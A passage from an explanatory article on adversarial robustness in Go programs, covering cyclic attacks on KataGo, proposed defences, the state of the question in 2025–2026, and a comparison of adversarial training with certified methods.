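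Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding one, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce those attacks. Latent adversarial training might reduce it by disturbing the network's internal activity instead of searching for an attack made of legal moves.

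Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, which might automatically discover cyclic attacks and train the agent to resist them. DeepNash's method has already worked in Stratego, whose game tree they describe as 10^175 times larger than Go's. A third possibility is to let the victim keep learning while an attacker looks for an exploit, though a victim that keeps learning can have exploitable behaviours of its own. They tested none of these remedies in Go.

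### The position in 2025 and 2026

David Wu describes the cyclic problem as "still unsolved" from a research perspective. The hand-made examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he expects some unusual configurations to keep causing failures. Go Magic published the article on 23 March 2026, but the conversation may be considerably older, because the host says the research came out "a year or two ago".

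By August 2026, KataGo had also released networks that use transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is a vendor's claim about ordinary strength, not a test of robustness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so the new design alone is no reason to assume the weakness is gone.

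As of October 2026, the newest KataGo network with published results against trained attackers appears to be from May 2024. There seems to be no published attack on the new transformer networks, and no published demonstration that any strong Go program withstands newly trained attackers. KataGo has changed since May 2024, so its current vulnerability could be higher or lower than the 56% measured then.

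### Comparison with certified methods

Developers can use adversarial training on almost any agent they already know how to train, while certified methods place much stricter demands on the game or the agent:

| Method | Main cost | Opponents covered | Size of game | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Finding new attackers | No guarantee beyond the attackers tested | Full-size Go | A variation on a known attack wins |
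| Exact or near-exact solution | Searching or storing enough of the game | Every legal opponent | Checkers, Othello, limit hold'em | The game is too large |
| Two-timescale training with a proof | An impractical number of training steps | Every opponent within the attack budget | Games whose policies fit in a table | The real agent is a neural network |
| Policy smoothing | Noise that weakens ordinary play | Limited changes to observations | Simple video games | The bound becomes useless in long games |
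| Search with safe re-solving | Solving part of the game at each decision | Every legal opponent, if the value estimates are accurate | No-limit hold'em | Nobody knows the largest error in the estimates |

Compute requirements are hard to compare directly because the games and hardware differ. The nine rounds of adversarial training used about 31% as much compute as training the original KataGo network. KataGo's own defence used less than 1% of its self-play games. The near-exact solution of limit hold'em, a far smaller game than Go, took 900 core-years.

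When a certified method fails, the failure is often obvious because the calculation is too large to finish or the bound allows every possible loss. The failure is harder to notice when the proof is correct but the deployed agent, like DeepStack, doesn't meet the proof's conditions.

Tseng and colleagues didn't test any certified defences, so their Go results are not evidence against them. No certified defence exists for the full 19 × 19 board. David Wu believes that 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6, is the largest board anyone has fully solved, and he thinks a proof for 7 × 7 is probably beyond current computers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer misjudged cyclic positions on boards as small as 11 × 11, which is still much larger than any solved board. Researchers therefore can't yet compare an exact solution with adversarial training on a board where the cyclic attack is known to work.

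Nine rounds of adversarial training stopped two new attackers from winning often against a victim with heavy search, but did not stop the last attacker trained during those rounds. The results also don't rule out that much more training would stop that kind of attacker.
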